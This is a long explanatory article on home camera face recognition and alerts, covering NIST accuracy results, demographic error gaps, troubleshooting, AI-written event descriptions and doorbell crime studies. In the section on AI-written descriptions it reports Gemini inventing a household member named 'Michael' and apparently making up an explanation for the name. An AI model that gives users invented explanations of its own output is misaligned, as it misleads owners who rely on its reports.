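In his talk *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) listed twins and siblings among the causes of high similarity scores between different people. Twins are not especially rare, since multiple births accounted for about 3.2% of babies born in the United States in 2022. Grother also quoted Apple's warning about Face ID, the feature that unlocks an iPhone. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at about 1 in 1,000,000, but says it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Grother noted that people can outperform software on faces they know well, and on twins and siblings when the picture is good enough, so camera owners may tell these people apart better than the software does.

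Repeat visits also break the assumption. Twenty strangers a day are seldom 20 new people, because the same postal worker and dog walkers come back. If the camera mistakes the postal worker for the owner's aunt on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday in similar light. "One wrong name every 100 days" is therefore an average over many homes. Most might go years without a wrong name, while a few might get the same one several times a week.

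The formula may overstate the risk in other respects. NIST usually measures the false match rate on pairs of the same sex and of similar age and origin, because software confuses those pairs most often. If 25 of the 50 stored people are women and the software never mistakes a woman for a man, a woman at the door can match only those 25. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, her chance of being given a wrong name falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%. NIST also warns that the formula does not work for systems that adjust their scores according to who else is in the library, or that search it without making every comparison.

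### What NIST found in 2025 and 2026

NIST tests the software developers submit using large collections of photographs that it keeps private, so developers cannot tune their software to the test pictures. The table gives recent results, most of them from the Federation of American Scientists. The one-to-many tests are closer to what a doorbell camera does than the one-to-one tests, which check only whether two pictures show the same person, as a passport gate does.

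| Test | Pictures | Wrong matches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-many, best algorithm, early 2025 | A mugshot against a library of 1.6 million mugshots | 0.3% of searches, about 1 in 300 | 0.05%, about 1 in 2,000 |
| One-to-one, best algorithm, January 2025 | Two good frontal portraits | 0.003% of comparisons, about 1 in 33,000 | 0.13%, about 1 in 800 |
| One-to-one, best algorithm, 30 March 2026 | Two mugshots | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | About 1 in 500 |
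| One-to-one, Iris ID's algorithm, March 2026 | Two border-crossing photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | 1.08%, about 1 in 93 |

The last row comes from *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. Iris ID's entry ranked 112th out of more than 350 algorithms in that category. Companies rarely issue press releases about middling results, but a buyer has no particular reason to assume that a $60 camera uses the top-ranked algorithm.

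Accuracy is still improving. The error rate in mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that error rates have halved roughly every two years over the long term. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of identification systems, announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people. It also reported at least 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa and border photographs. IDEMIA gave no absolute error rates, so the improvement could be from 5% to 3% or from 0.5% to 0.3%.

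The error rate in the mugshot test would be much lower with a household-sized library. When the rates are small, the wrong-name rate is roughly the library size multiplied by the false match rate. A wrong-name rate of 0.3% against 1.6 million mugshots therefore implies a false match rate of about 1 in 500 million, provided that the algorithm compares the face with each mugshot separately. With 50 stored people, the same software at the same threshold would give a wrong name to about one stranger in ten million.

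No household should expect that figure from a doorbell, but it helps in diagnosing mistakes. If a camera regularly gives family names to unrelated visitors, the size of the library is an unlikely cause. Poor pictures, a weaker algorithm, mixed-up profiles or a more lenient threshold are more likely. Makers of home cameras have some reason to choose a lenient threshold, because the software then misses fewer residents, and a much higher false match rate is acceptable with a library of 50 than with a police database.

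### Why results on posed portraits do not carry over

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent cooperative live-capture mugshot images", taken with an attendant present. NIST says the camera for a mugshot stands around 2 metres away and the subject is usually told to look at it. Ring's 1080p cameras can recognise people only up to about the same distance, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between a police station and a doorstep. The police photographer also controls the light and can retake the picture. A courier at the door may be looking at the parcel, wearing a cap and standing with the sun behind him.

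Even a modest loss of control over how pictures are taken can greatly increase errors. The Federation of American Scientists looked at how the best system for mugshot searches performed when it compared pictures from a kiosk with a library of visa photographs. Misses rose about 18-fold, from roughly one in 500 to one in 30. People at a kiosk stand still, close to the lens, in indoor light, so a doorbell camera at dusk will often do worse.

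Canmetin and colleagues argue that benchmarks like NIST's can't predict performance on a rainy street. They acknowledge that NIST has added webcam pictures from service desks, which make up 14% of the dataset, but consider these still too tidy. In slides responding to the article, NIST accepts that it doesn't hold pictures with every possible defect, but rejects the idea that high error rates appear only in bad pictures, because false matches between similar-looking people occur in excellent portraits too. At a front door, poor pictures will raise the rate of missed recognitions well above the published figures, and the software can still confuse two brothers in a perfect picture.

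Poor pictures may also cause wrong names, but this is less settled. NIST says they can increase or reduce the differences in false matches between groups of people, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully measured the effect. Grother's talk gives two reasons for concern.

Very small faces can cause false matches. When Grother's team compared a picture of 32 by 24 pixels with a 142 by 142 picture of a different person, the pair received a high similarity score. The smaller picture had too little detail to tell the two people apart, but the network, which had learned from better pictures, still produced a faceprint. Frigate's default minimum for a face is 750 pixels, close to the 768 in that picture, so its users have good reason to raise the minimum.

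Head angle also affects accuracy. Grother found that both the false match rate and the miss rate rise as a face turns to the side. A system can therefore give a half-turned face somebody else's name, as well as fail to recognize it, and no threshold setting avoids both errors. A system can reduce them by refusing to compare faces that are too small or turned too far, but it will then send more generic alerts.

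Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which recognition can be expected to work. These conditions cover head angle, light, expression, resolution, blur, covered features, closed eyes and compression. One version of his diagram limits the head to 5 degrees of turn or nod and 8 degrees of sideways tilt, which is about what a passport photograph allows.

The best algorithms now work far outside those limits. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a library with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, on pictures including one in shadow, one with his head pitched by 55 degrees and one in full profile. Most or all of them still failed on a few other pictures. This demonstration used one man's face, so it gives no error rate, but it shows that a steep angle no longer rules out recognition.

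The software NIST tests can differ from the software in a home camera, so accuracy figures may not carry over even if the test pictures match doorstep pictures. NIST evaluates prototypes that companies choose to submit. In late 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*, the agency was preparing a report on how these prototypes differ from the algorithms in use. Home camera software also has to process millions of short clips using little computation, which may favour a smaller network than the one a company would submit for testing.

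### The makers' own limits

Ring and Blink publish the conditions in which face recognition works best, but neither gives an error rate on its help page for the feature.

| | Ring Familiar Faces | Blink Known Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Up to 3 to 4 m for 2K and 4K cameras, about 2 m for 1080p | Best from 0.5 to 3 m, possibly weaker from 3 to 4 m and beyond |
| Mounting height | 1.2 m for a doorbell | No figure |
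| Light | Best in daylight, worse in low light or high contrast | Best in daylight or infrared night mode, worse in low light or high contrast |
| Movement | Best when people walk straight towards the camera | Best when people walk straight towards the camera |
| Face coverings | Masks, sunglasses and helmets can block features | The same |
| Error rate | None | None |

The distances are not directly comparable, because Ring gives an outer limit and Blink gives a comfortable range. Neither company says what share of people its software recognises at a given distance, so a camera that named residents on 95% of their approaches at 3 metres could be described in the same way as one that named them on 60%.

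The range also determines how much time the software has to recognise someone walking past the camera. At a normal walking pace of about 1.3 metres a second, a person covers the last 4 metres in about three seconds and the last 2 metres in about a second and a half. Recognition is easier at a doorbell, because visitors usually stop in front of it, but someone leaning in to press the button may be closer than Blink's lower limit of half a metre.

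The viewing angles in the table support Ring's advice on height. The table shows how steeply a doorbell at Ring's recommended height and a floodlight camera at 2.5 metres are angled up or down to the face of a person looking straight ahead. It assumes eye heights of 1.6 metres for an adult and 1.1 metres for a child.

| Camera and person | At 1 m | At 2 m | At 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorbell at 1.2 m, adult | 22° up | 11° up | 8° up |
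| Doorbell at 1.2 m, child | 6° down | 3° down | 2° down |
| Floodlight at 2.5 m, adult | 42° down | 24° down | 17° down |
| Floodlight at 2.5 m, child | 54° down | 35° down | 25° down |

According to Ring, a higher camera recognises people only when they come closer. As a person approaches, their face fills more pixels, but the camera also sees it from a steeper angle. A high camera may therefore have only a narrow zone in which the face is large enough and front-on enough to recognise. A floodlight camera that rarely recognises anyone may be working as well as its position allows.

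Without an official error rate, buyers tend to rely on reviewers and neighbours, whose tests are often too small to reveal much. If a tester records no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A camera that gives no wrong names to 30 strangers could therefore still have a wrong-name rate of 10%, and it takes about 300 strangers without an error to suggest a rate below 1%. Thirty visits by the same friend are much weaker evidence than visits by 30 different people. A useful review would report results for residents and strangers separately, with the distance and lighting for each.

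### Differences by skin colour, sex and age

Error rates also depend on who is at the door, and they differ much more for false matches, where the camera gives someone the wrong name, than for missed recognitions. NIST finds more false matches among people from Africa and Asia than among Eastern Europeans, among women than men, and among the old and the very young, though some algorithms don't follow this pattern.

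The Federation of American Scientists calculated that, on average, the ten most accurate one-to-one algorithms had a false match rate about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The average rate was also 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. At the extremes, the top algorithm of March 2025 falsely matched two different West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, compared with about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

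At those rates, if a family had stored a Nigerian grandmother's face, each visiting friend of similar age and background would have about a 2% chance of appearing on the phone under her name. A Polish father's colleagues would each have less than a 0.01% chance of appearing under his. Those figures apply to one algorithm at one threshold. The same ratios matter much less if the starting rate is tiny. The household in the earlier calculation got a wrong name every 100 days. If its false match rate were 23 times higher, it would get one about every four days, which an owner would certainly notice. If the rate started at one in ten million strangers, the owner would not notice a 23-fold increase.

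One-to-many searches show similar gaps between groups, but part of the gap can come from the make-up of the library. NIST used photographs of men and women from four regions to search a library of about 350,000 people. One algorithm gave false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The library contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so East Asian women had more people from their own group to be mistaken for. Adjusted for that difference, their false match rate per comparison was roughly 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so gaps as large as the first algorithm's are avoidable.

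Most false matches occur between people of the same background. A camera is therefore more likely to give a visitor the wrong name if the visitor resembles someone the household has stored. A family whose relatives, friends and neighbours share its background will get more wrong names than an average error rate would suggest.

None of these tests measures skin colour directly. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear how far skin tone, rather than facial structure, explains the differences. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that many articles cite on this subject, tested software that guessed whether a face was male or female. It found much worse results for darker-skinned women, but it didn't test face recognition.

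Training data is part of the explanation. A network trained on few faces from one group may not learn what distinguishes its members, and older research found that algorithms developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces, while Western ones did better on white faces. The software normally applies the same match threshold to everyone, so this difference leads to errors. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. That would protect the grandmother's friends but would also cause more missed recognitions for the whole household.

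The size of the differences in practice is disputed. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that his company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. The Federation adds that results for small groups are noisy, and that wrongly labelled photographs can look like false matches and may be more common for some countries. However, a company's account of its own product is no stronger evidence than NIST's tests, and there is also evidence of real differences outside the laboratory. When the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition in shops, it found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

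Missed recognitions differ less between groups in NIST's tests, and the differences come mostly from how the photos are taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives as examples under-exposure of dark skin, over-exposure of fair skin, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people. Border officials can correct these problems for each traveller, but a doorbell stays at one height and often has a bright sky behind the visitor. The gaps could therefore be wider at a front door than in NIST's figures, with dark-skinned residents missed more often at dusk and tall residents missed more often at close range.

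Age affects accuracy mainly because faces change. Grother showed results for a Clearview AI algorithm on a library of 1.6 million border photographs. Ten years after the stored picture was taken, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been photographed in their early teens. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60. A home camera that keeps adding recent pictures should largely avoid this problem, but it may not recognize a teenager whose profile contains only childhood photographs. There is less evidence on younger children. NIST's comparison of groups in one-to-many searches covers only adults, and Canmetin and colleagues note that a British test used to support police deployments left out children under 12.

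Ring says its models are "tested across diverse demographic groups, including gender, ethnicity, age, and appearance variations", and Blink uses almost the same words. Both add that misidentification can occur. Neither help page gives the results, the number of people tested or the largest difference between groups. NIST also tests across groups and has found gaps ranging from threefold to 200-fold, so a Nigerian or Chinese family can't tell from Ring's statement whether the camera will work as well for them as for their neighbours. They would need both error rates for each group, measured at the threshold Ring uses and on pictures from its cameras.

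## How to find and reduce false alerts

A false alert misidentifies what the camera saw, for example by reporting a shadow as a person or one visitor as another. An unwanted alert is accurate but useless to the owner, such as a notice that a stranger has walked past the gate. Better software could stop a camera from reporting the neighbour's cat as a person, but the camera would still report the neighbour. Only changing the camera's settings or position can stop unwanted alerts.

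A camera can also fail by sending nothing at all, and an owner won't find those failures by scrolling through the alerts.

### Which step went wrong

An owner can usually tell which step failed by comparing the wording of the alert with the recording and the face library.

| What went wrong | How to tell | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without a person | A plain motion alert, and a clip of light, leaves or an insect | Activity zone, sensitivity, or alerts for people only |
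| An animal or object taken for a person | A "Person" alert, and nobody in the clip | Move the object or the zone |
| A picture, pet or television taken for a face | A profile in the library that shows no real visitor | Delete the profile and turn the camera away from the cause |
| A wrong name | A named alert, and someone else in the clip | Remove wrong pictures from the named person's profile |
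| A resident reported as a stranger | "New Face", "unfamiliar face" or plain "Person" for someone in the library | Check for a duplicate profile, then light and angle |
| One person in several profiles | The same face twice in the library | Merge the profiles |
| Several people in one profile | Different faces under one name | Move or delete the wrong pictures |

The pattern of motion alerts over several days is more useful than any single clip. Shadows trigger alerts at about the same hour on sunny days, headlights after dark, and branches when it is windy. An insect or a strand of spider's web close to the lens reflects the camera's infrared night light and appears as a bright, blurred streak. Empty clips from battery cameras are harder to judge because the video starts only after the heat sensor has reacted, and someone walking quickly may have left by then.

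Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* lists several mistakes that its cameras can make. A T-shirt with a picture of a dog may set off an animal alert, and the camera may mistake a crawling person for a pet. If the user has switched off animal alerts, an intruder who stays low might therefore not set off a notification.

Owners also report that cameras mistake animals for people. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need* (2025) quotes a user who complained that the software had reported a dog on a walk across the street as a person on the porch. Someone was presumably walking the dog, so the software may have detected a real person but got the location wrong. If false alerts for a person keep coming from exactly the same spot, the likely cause is a fixed object, such as a coat on a hook or a garden statue.

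Indoor cameras encounter more images of faces that they can mistake for real people. Google warns that a camera may mistake someone on a television for a person in the room, or count a person and their reflection in a mirror as two people. A framed portrait of a resident could cause a more confusing error. If her face is saved in the software's library of known faces, the software may match the portrait to her correctly but wrongly report that she is in the room.

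When the camera gives a visitor the wrong name, the owner should open that name's profile and check the pictures. If some show the visitor, removing those pictures should help, and Google advises doing so as soon as possible. If all the pictures show the named person and the visitor is a close relative, the cause is probably their resemblance, which removing pictures won't fix.

When a camera reports a resident as a stranger, the wording of the alert can help identify the cause. On a Ring camera, a resident who sets off a "New Face" alert probably has a second, unnamed profile, while a plain "Person" alert suggests a problem with distance, light or angle. Google makes a similar distinction and sends a person alert when the camera can't determine whether it recognises the face. Blink sends a generic alert in both cases, so Blink users have to check the library for a duplicate profile.

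Small changes in appearance can split a person's profile. In T3's *Ring's latest AI feature has completely changed the way I use my*, the reviewer appeared in her own library as "unknown" when she wore a ponytail or had her hood up. She still recommended the feature and said this happened only occasionally. Ben Schoon, a Nest owner, had a much worse experience. In 9to5Google's *Google Home will try to make Nest Cam 'Familiar Faces' more reliable*, he described five years of cameras that failed to recognise people they recorded daily and confused one person with another. Neither writer counted the errors, so their accounts can't show which brand is more accurate.

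If only one camera never identifies anyone, recognition may be off for that camera. Blink owners, for example, have to turn it on again after a reset.

### Failures that produce no alert

Ring's alert names only the first familiar face in a group, so a second person can arrive without the owner knowing. Ring says the event history, timeline and written description include any others the software recognised, but the owner has little reason to look there. If a Google Nest camera detects a familiar and an unfamiliar face at the same time, the alert is about the unfamiliar one. So if a daughter comes home with a stranger, a Ring owner would see her name, while a Nest owner would be told of an unfamiliar face. Ring owners can test this by having a resident walk to the door five seconds ahead of a friend who is not in the library.

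A muted resident may still set off an occasional "Person" alert, but the more serious risk is silence when the software mistakes a stranger for that resident. A rough estimate of how often that happens is:

silent strangers = strangers the camera measures × wrong-name rate × share of wrong names that belong to muted people

In the invented household from the discussion of match thresholds, the camera mistook 6 of 600 strangers for named people at a threshold of 0.80. If the owner had muted alerts for 3 of 10 named people, and the errors were spread evenly among the ten, about two of those six strangers would have come to the door without an alert. The owner can look for such visits by filtering the history by each muted person's name and checking who is in the clips.

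Unnamed strangers can also fill up Blink's 50-profile library. Once it is full, a new cleaner would have no profile and would presumably keep setting off generic alerts. A household with 10 named people has 40 places left, and an unnamed profile lasts 30 days if the person doesn't return. The library will therefore fill up if more than about 1.3 new faces a day (40 ÷ 30) come close enough to the camera. With four a day, it would be full in 10 days.

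Features that reduce the number of alerts also hide some events. Blink's Single Event Alert combines notifications that seem to belong to one activity. In the company's example, a delivery that used to cause five alerts now causes one. Blink began introducing the feature in the United States, except Illinois, in June, and it is on by default for subscribers who use written descriptions (Blink, 2026). Ring has a feature of the same name that owners can turn on or off.

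Ring's Unusual Event Alert compares each event with recent activity and notifies the owner only about those that depart from the pattern, according to Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*. At a house with three deliveries a day, a parcel thief in a courier's jacket might fit the pattern and trigger no alert. Ring still saves all the recordings, and the owner can read why Ring marked an event as unusual.

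Recognition also stops when a subscription lapses. On Google's system, the face library may be missing because the subscription expired or because the owner turned familiar faces off on every camera. Turning recognition off on every camera and back on is therefore a risky way to fix a fault.

Visits that the camera never detected are the hardest failures to find, because a camera that records only on motion will have no clip of them. *Best video doorbells 2026* (Gallagher, 2026), a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that good doorbells detected someone up to 2.5 metres away, while poor ones might not detect motion at all. An owner can discover missed visits only by walking up to the door to test the camera or by comparing the alerts with a separate list of visits.

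### Errors in AI-written descriptions

Ring, Blink, Google and Apple can now describe what happened in a clip, for example "Person leaving package on porch". Ring uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and produces text, along with filters meant to keep the descriptions appropriate. The model describes only the first few seconds of each event so that the alert can go out before the event ends. If a visitor waits on the step for a while and then picks up a parcel, the description may mention only the arrival. Ring lists poor light, bad weather, distance, fast movement and complicated scenes as common causes of mistakes.

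Google's version uses Gemini, its general-purpose AI model, and requires the Advanced plan. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a notification may first read "Person seen" and later change to something like "Person rides bike outside". Every evening, a summary called the Home Brief covers the whole day.

Gemini's descriptions can also include sounds. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of an owner asking when glass broke in the hallway. However, a sound appears in a description only if something visible has already triggered a recording. If a window breaks out of view and nothing moves in front of the camera, a search of the descriptions won't find it.

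Apple introduced descriptions of camera footage in the test version of iOS 27 in June 2026. An Apple TV in the home does much of the analysis. A reviewer for iDrop News tried the software for about a week with five outdoor cameras (*Apple Intelligence Wakes HomeKit Secure Video from Its Timeline Nightmare*, 2026). He found it remarkably good at identifying animals and activities, with descriptions such as "Someone pulled weeds in the yard." It was worse than iOS 26 at recognising his family, which he attributed to a new model in an early test version.

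Most of the documented errors concern Gemini, and many involve misidentified objects. Schoon tried it for a couple of weeks in late 2025, and 9to5Google published his results. Gemini described a disc golf cart as a bicycle and wrongly reported that he was loading it into the car. When his wife took the rubbish out, it described her as placing a package on the porch. Halfway through one event, it started describing his leaf blower as a rake. Yet it correctly identified the make and model of both family cars, and once recognised that he was cooking chicken.

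Some mistakes would matter more in an emergency. Schoon also cited a test by The Verge in which Gemini called a homeowner's shotgun a "garden tool" and left a knife out of the summary. An owner who searched the history for "gun" might have found nothing, even though the camera had recorded the shotgun.

Other descriptions included people who were not there. In October 2025, Android Authority reported that one user's Home Brief described someone entering the living room, sitting in a recliner and coming back that evening, though the user said nobody had been home for 24 hours. Another user's indoor cameras mistook the headlights of passing cars for a person moving in the room. A summary can make such errors more convincing by combining several false detections into a plausible story.

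Gemini has also produced names that nobody in the household recognised. Android Authority (2025) described a summary saying that "Michael" had taken out the trash at a home where no Michael lived. When the user asked why, the assistant reportedly answered that the camera could identify faces the user hadn't named. A household face library can't supply a name that nobody has entered, so the language model may well have made up both the name and the explanation. Google acknowledged that recognition was imperfect and said it was working on it, but that doesn't explain the name.

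These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Most come from Reddit users who posted because something odd had happened, and some users in the same discussions called their summaries "spot on". Many of the reports date from the first weeks of early access. By the end of 2025, Google had stopped describing events that contained only motion and improved the software's ability to tell cats from dogs at a distance. In June 2026, it let owners save their pets' names and types to reduce mistakes.

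The software still misidentified animals for some owners after the 2025 updates. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* relayed complaints from a user in Australia. The software kept reporting raccoons, which don't live wild there, even though the user had given Australia as the home's location. It also described kangaroos and wallabies as people, though it sometimes identified kangaroos correctly.

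A description is a good way to find a clip, but the owner should watch the clip before acting on the description. When a Ring owner shares a video, the description goes with it, so neighbours or police could receive a false statement about what a visitor did. Owners of Google cameras can use events that Gemini recognises to control lights and other devices, and a mistaken description could trigger those devices.

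### A two-week alert log

Buyers can't look up a rate of false alerts or wrong names, because neither of the main consumer guides, from Which? and Consumer Reports, gives one. Which? has tested 55 doorbells, checking whether each one detects events such as a person arriving and whether the notification is clear and leads to the clip. It advises against two models, partly because their notifications were unreliable. Consumer Reports' *10 Best Video Doorbell Cameras of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed* (2026) measures how quickly alerts arrive and live video loads, along with picture quality, smart features, privacy and security. Its smart features score no longer counts anything that needs a subscription, so it leaves out face recognition on Ring, Blink, Google and Apple systems.

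An owner can measure this at home in two weeks:

1. Turn on alerts for everyone, including muted residents, and turn off features that group or filter alerts. Change nothing else for a week.
2. For each alert, write down the time, the exact wording and what the clip shows. Label it useful, unwanted, false or unclear.
3. Keep a separate list of deliveries, visits and arrivals that the household knows about, whether or not the camera sent an alert.
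4. At the end of the week, find the largest group of bad alerts with a common cause and change one setting that should reduce it.
5. Repeat the log for another week.

Changing two settings at once might give a better result, but the owner wouldn't know which one had helped or which had caused any missed visits.

In this invented example, most of the false alerts in the first week come from the pavement, so the owner narrows the activity zone to the path and the step.

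| | Week one | Week two, with a tighter zone |
|---|---|---|
| No person in the clip (false) | 40 | 20 |
| Passers-by (unwanted) | 170 | 20 |
| Useful | 70 | 67 |
| All alerts | 280 | 107 |
| Share that are useful | 25% | 63% |
| Share that show a real person | 86% | 81% |

The tighter zone has cut the bad alerts from 30 a day to about 6, but the share of alerts that show a real person has also fallen, from 240 out of 280 to 87 out of 107. It fell because the zone removed 150 alerts about passers-by, who are real people, so the remaining false alerts make up a larger part of a much smaller total. Judged by that share alone, the camera has become worse, and the owner could raise the share by pointing the camera at a busy pavement, which would add more alerts about passers-by.

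The share of alerts that are useful is closer to what the owner wants, but it can mislead too. Suppose an even smaller zone produced 20 useful alerts and 2 bad ones. About 91% of the alerts would be useful, but the camera would have missed most of the household's visitors. It is better to use both the number of bad alerts per day and the share of known visits that caused an alert.

The second figure requires the list of known visits. In the example, useful alerts fell from 70 to 67, which may only mean that fewer people came. If the household had listed 72 visits in the first week and 69 in the second, the camera would have reported 97% of them in both weeks, and the new zone would not have made it miss more visits. If the second week had 75 visits, the camera would have missed eight, and the owner should check which way those people came.

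Weekly counts also vary by chance. As a rough guide, a change from a to b is hard to explain by chance alone if the difference is more than twice the square root of a + b. The false alerts fell by 20, which is more than twice the square root of 60, or about 15. For the useful alerts, the threshold is about 23, so a fall of three could easily be chance. But false alerts often come in bursts, and one windy night can cause 15 of them, so the test is worth repeating if the weather was very different in the two weeks.

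Owners who use recognition should keep a second tally of residents who came close to the camera. If 40 arrivals by residents produced 32 right names, 7 generic alerts and 1 wrong name, the missed-recognition rate was 20% (8 of 40). Dividing the tally by time of day may show that nearly all the misses came after sunset, in which case better lighting is the obvious thing to try. Two weeks is too short to measure how often the camera gives strangers a wrong name, unless it does so constantly.

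### Remedies and their costs

An activity zone is a part of the picture that the owner marks so that only movement inside it causes an alert. It is usually the best remedy for passers-by and traffic. But the zone is drawn on a flat picture and does not directly account for distance, so someone on the pavement can overlap a zone drawn over the garden path if the pavement appears behind it. According to Sharma's November report, Google has made zone boundaries more precise on its newest wired cameras to reduce alerts from cars, animals and movement just outside the zone. Google gave no figures, so owners would learn more from a log of alerts kept before and after the update. A small zone can miss people who cross the lawn, and it gives the owner less warning because visitors are closer when the alert comes.

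Lower sensitivity reduces alerts from small or distant movements, but it can conflict with face recognition. Recognition works best when someone walks straight towards the camera, but a heat sensor reacts less to that than to someone crossing its view. A battery camera aimed along a path to capture faces may therefore be the first to miss a visitor when the owner lowers the sensitivity. After any change, the owner should walk up the path several times, by day and after dark, and check that each approach sets off an alert.

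Limiting alerts to people removes most alerts caused by leaves, shadows and headlights. But if the software classifies a person as an animal, or doesn't classify them at all, the owner gets no alert. Leaving recording on for all motion lets the owner still find the clip later.

A camera's position affects both detection and recognition. Google recommends a height of about 1.2 metres for doorbells and 1.8 to 2.4 metres for other cameras, pointed along a path or drive and within 3 metres of where people walk towards them. Alarm.com's *Familiar Face Analytics*, a guide to a doorbell feature that security installers sell in the United States, gives a shorter range of 1.5 metres or less and says the feature isn't intended for busy walkways. A lower camera gets better pictures of faces but is easier to reach and damage, and a camera pointed at the path may no longer cover the car. The angle also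 determines how much of the neighbours' property is in view.

A porch light can help the camera recognise people after dark, but it attracts insects and can make faces harder to see if it shines into the lens. Google suggests checking the camera's view for glare at different times of day. A Blink camera may not need extra light, because its infrared night mode also suits recognition. Blink also recommends keeping the lens free of dirt and condensation, and setting the video quality to "Best" on 720p and 1080p models, though this setting probably uses more battery power and data.

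Cleaning up profiles is free but takes time, and the owner may have to keep doing it. Google recommends checking them regularly for the first few weeks, especially after adding someone. Alarm.com recommends at least five pictures for a new profile, including some taken by day, at twilight and in infrared at night. Varied pictures may also help with changes in appearance, such as the T3 reviewer's ponytail. Schoon reset his Nest library several times over the years, but the results became poor again each time. Google has since added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for individual faces, but he expected only a modest improvement from them.

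Muting alerts for residents removes the most repetitive ones, and Alarm.com's doorbell lets the owner get alerts only for unfamiliar people. But a stranger mistaken for a muted resident would cause no alert, so before muting someone, the owner should check a few weeks of clips under that person's name. If any show somebody else, alerts for that name should stay on.

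## What recognition adds for the owner

Companies sell home cameras largely on the promise of less crime, then sell recognition as an improvement to those cameras. Evidence about cameras is therefore often used to support claims about recognition. But the crime studies described here compare places or periods with and without cameras, and none compares cameras that name people with cameras that don't.

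### Burglary

When Amazon bought Ring in 2018, it claimed that a police pilot in Los Angeles had cut burglaries "by as much as 55%". MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) checked that claim and two other trials against public crime figures.

| Trial | Design | Source of the devices | Reported change in burglaries | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilshire Park, Los Angeles, from May 2015 | About 40 doorbells in roughly 10% of homes, compared with surrounding neighbourhoods | Ring, free of charge | Down 55% in six months, according to Ring | Public figures for the three districts involved show an increase |
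| West Valley City, Utah, September 2017 to August 2018 | Doorbells for about 10% of 764 homes, with 754 homes next door as a control group | The city distributed them | Down 41% with doorbells and 50% without | Ring offered discounts in both areas, so control homes may have had doorbells too |
| Newark, New Jersey, April to July 2018 | More than 500 doorbells and cameras in two neighbourhoods, compared with the same months of 2017 | Ring, as a donation | Down more than 50%, according to Ring | Burglaries fell by up to 65% in other parts of the city |

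The Los Angeles police also analysed ten months of burglaries in Wilshire Park and found 21% fewer than a year earlier. Burglaries nearby had risen, so they adjusted the figure to a 42% reduction relative to other neighbourhoods. Half of that reduction therefore depends on which neighbourhoods they chose for comparison. Neither Ring nor the police released the data, and outsiders could not fully check the result without the exact boundaries. In 2017, Wilshire Park had more burglaries than in any of the previous seven years. The homeowners' association in neighbouring Country Club Park said Ring had run a parallel test there with 200 devices, but Ring never reported a result.

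The trial was also too small to rule out chance. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told MIT Technology Review that the change could be random variation. Chance could easily produce a fall from 11 burglaries to 5, for example, which is a drop of 55%. The Los Angeles police also announced that no household with one of the doorbells had been burgled in the first six months. According to the consumer organisation Checkbook, about one American home in 50 is broken into each year. At that rate, 40 homes without the doorbells would have about a 67% chance of having no burglaries in six months (0.99⁴⁰). The trial also followed a spike in burglaries, according to the police notice, and numbers often fall after a spike even if nobody intervenes.

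In West Valley City, burglaries fell 41% in the area with doorbells and 50% in the area without them. At one burglary per 50 homes a year, an area of that size would start with about 15, so the gap would be one or two burglaries, too few to show that doorbells attract burglars. This was the only one of the three trials that Ring did not run, and it found no benefit. By then Ring had used the Los Angeles figure to sell discount schemes to other cities, which had committed at least $420,000 by September 2018.

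Later checks with more data have not found the large effect either. CNET compared monthly theft rates in the 12 months before and after three of Ring's earliest police partnerships began and found minimal impact, according to Techdirt's *Ring Continues To Insist Its Cameras Reduce Crime*. MIT Media Lab researchers found no significant correlation between the 2019 rates of thefts and break-ins in Los Angeles and posts on Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing videos locally. Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?* reported this as a sign that the cameras may have little effect on crime. The MIT result is weak evidence because the researchers counted posts rather than cameras, and people may buy more cameras where crime is already high.

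Research on police cameras in public places is much stronger. *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026) reviews it and reports that overall crime fell by about 13% relative to comparison areas, with no significant effect on violent crime. Crime fell by about 15% where staff watched the pictures live, but not significantly where nobody did. Most doorbells are closer to the second case, since people usually look at a clip after an alert, if at all. An owner who answers an alert and speaks to the visitor through the doorbell comes closer to live monitoring, but these studies can't show how well this use of a doorbell works.

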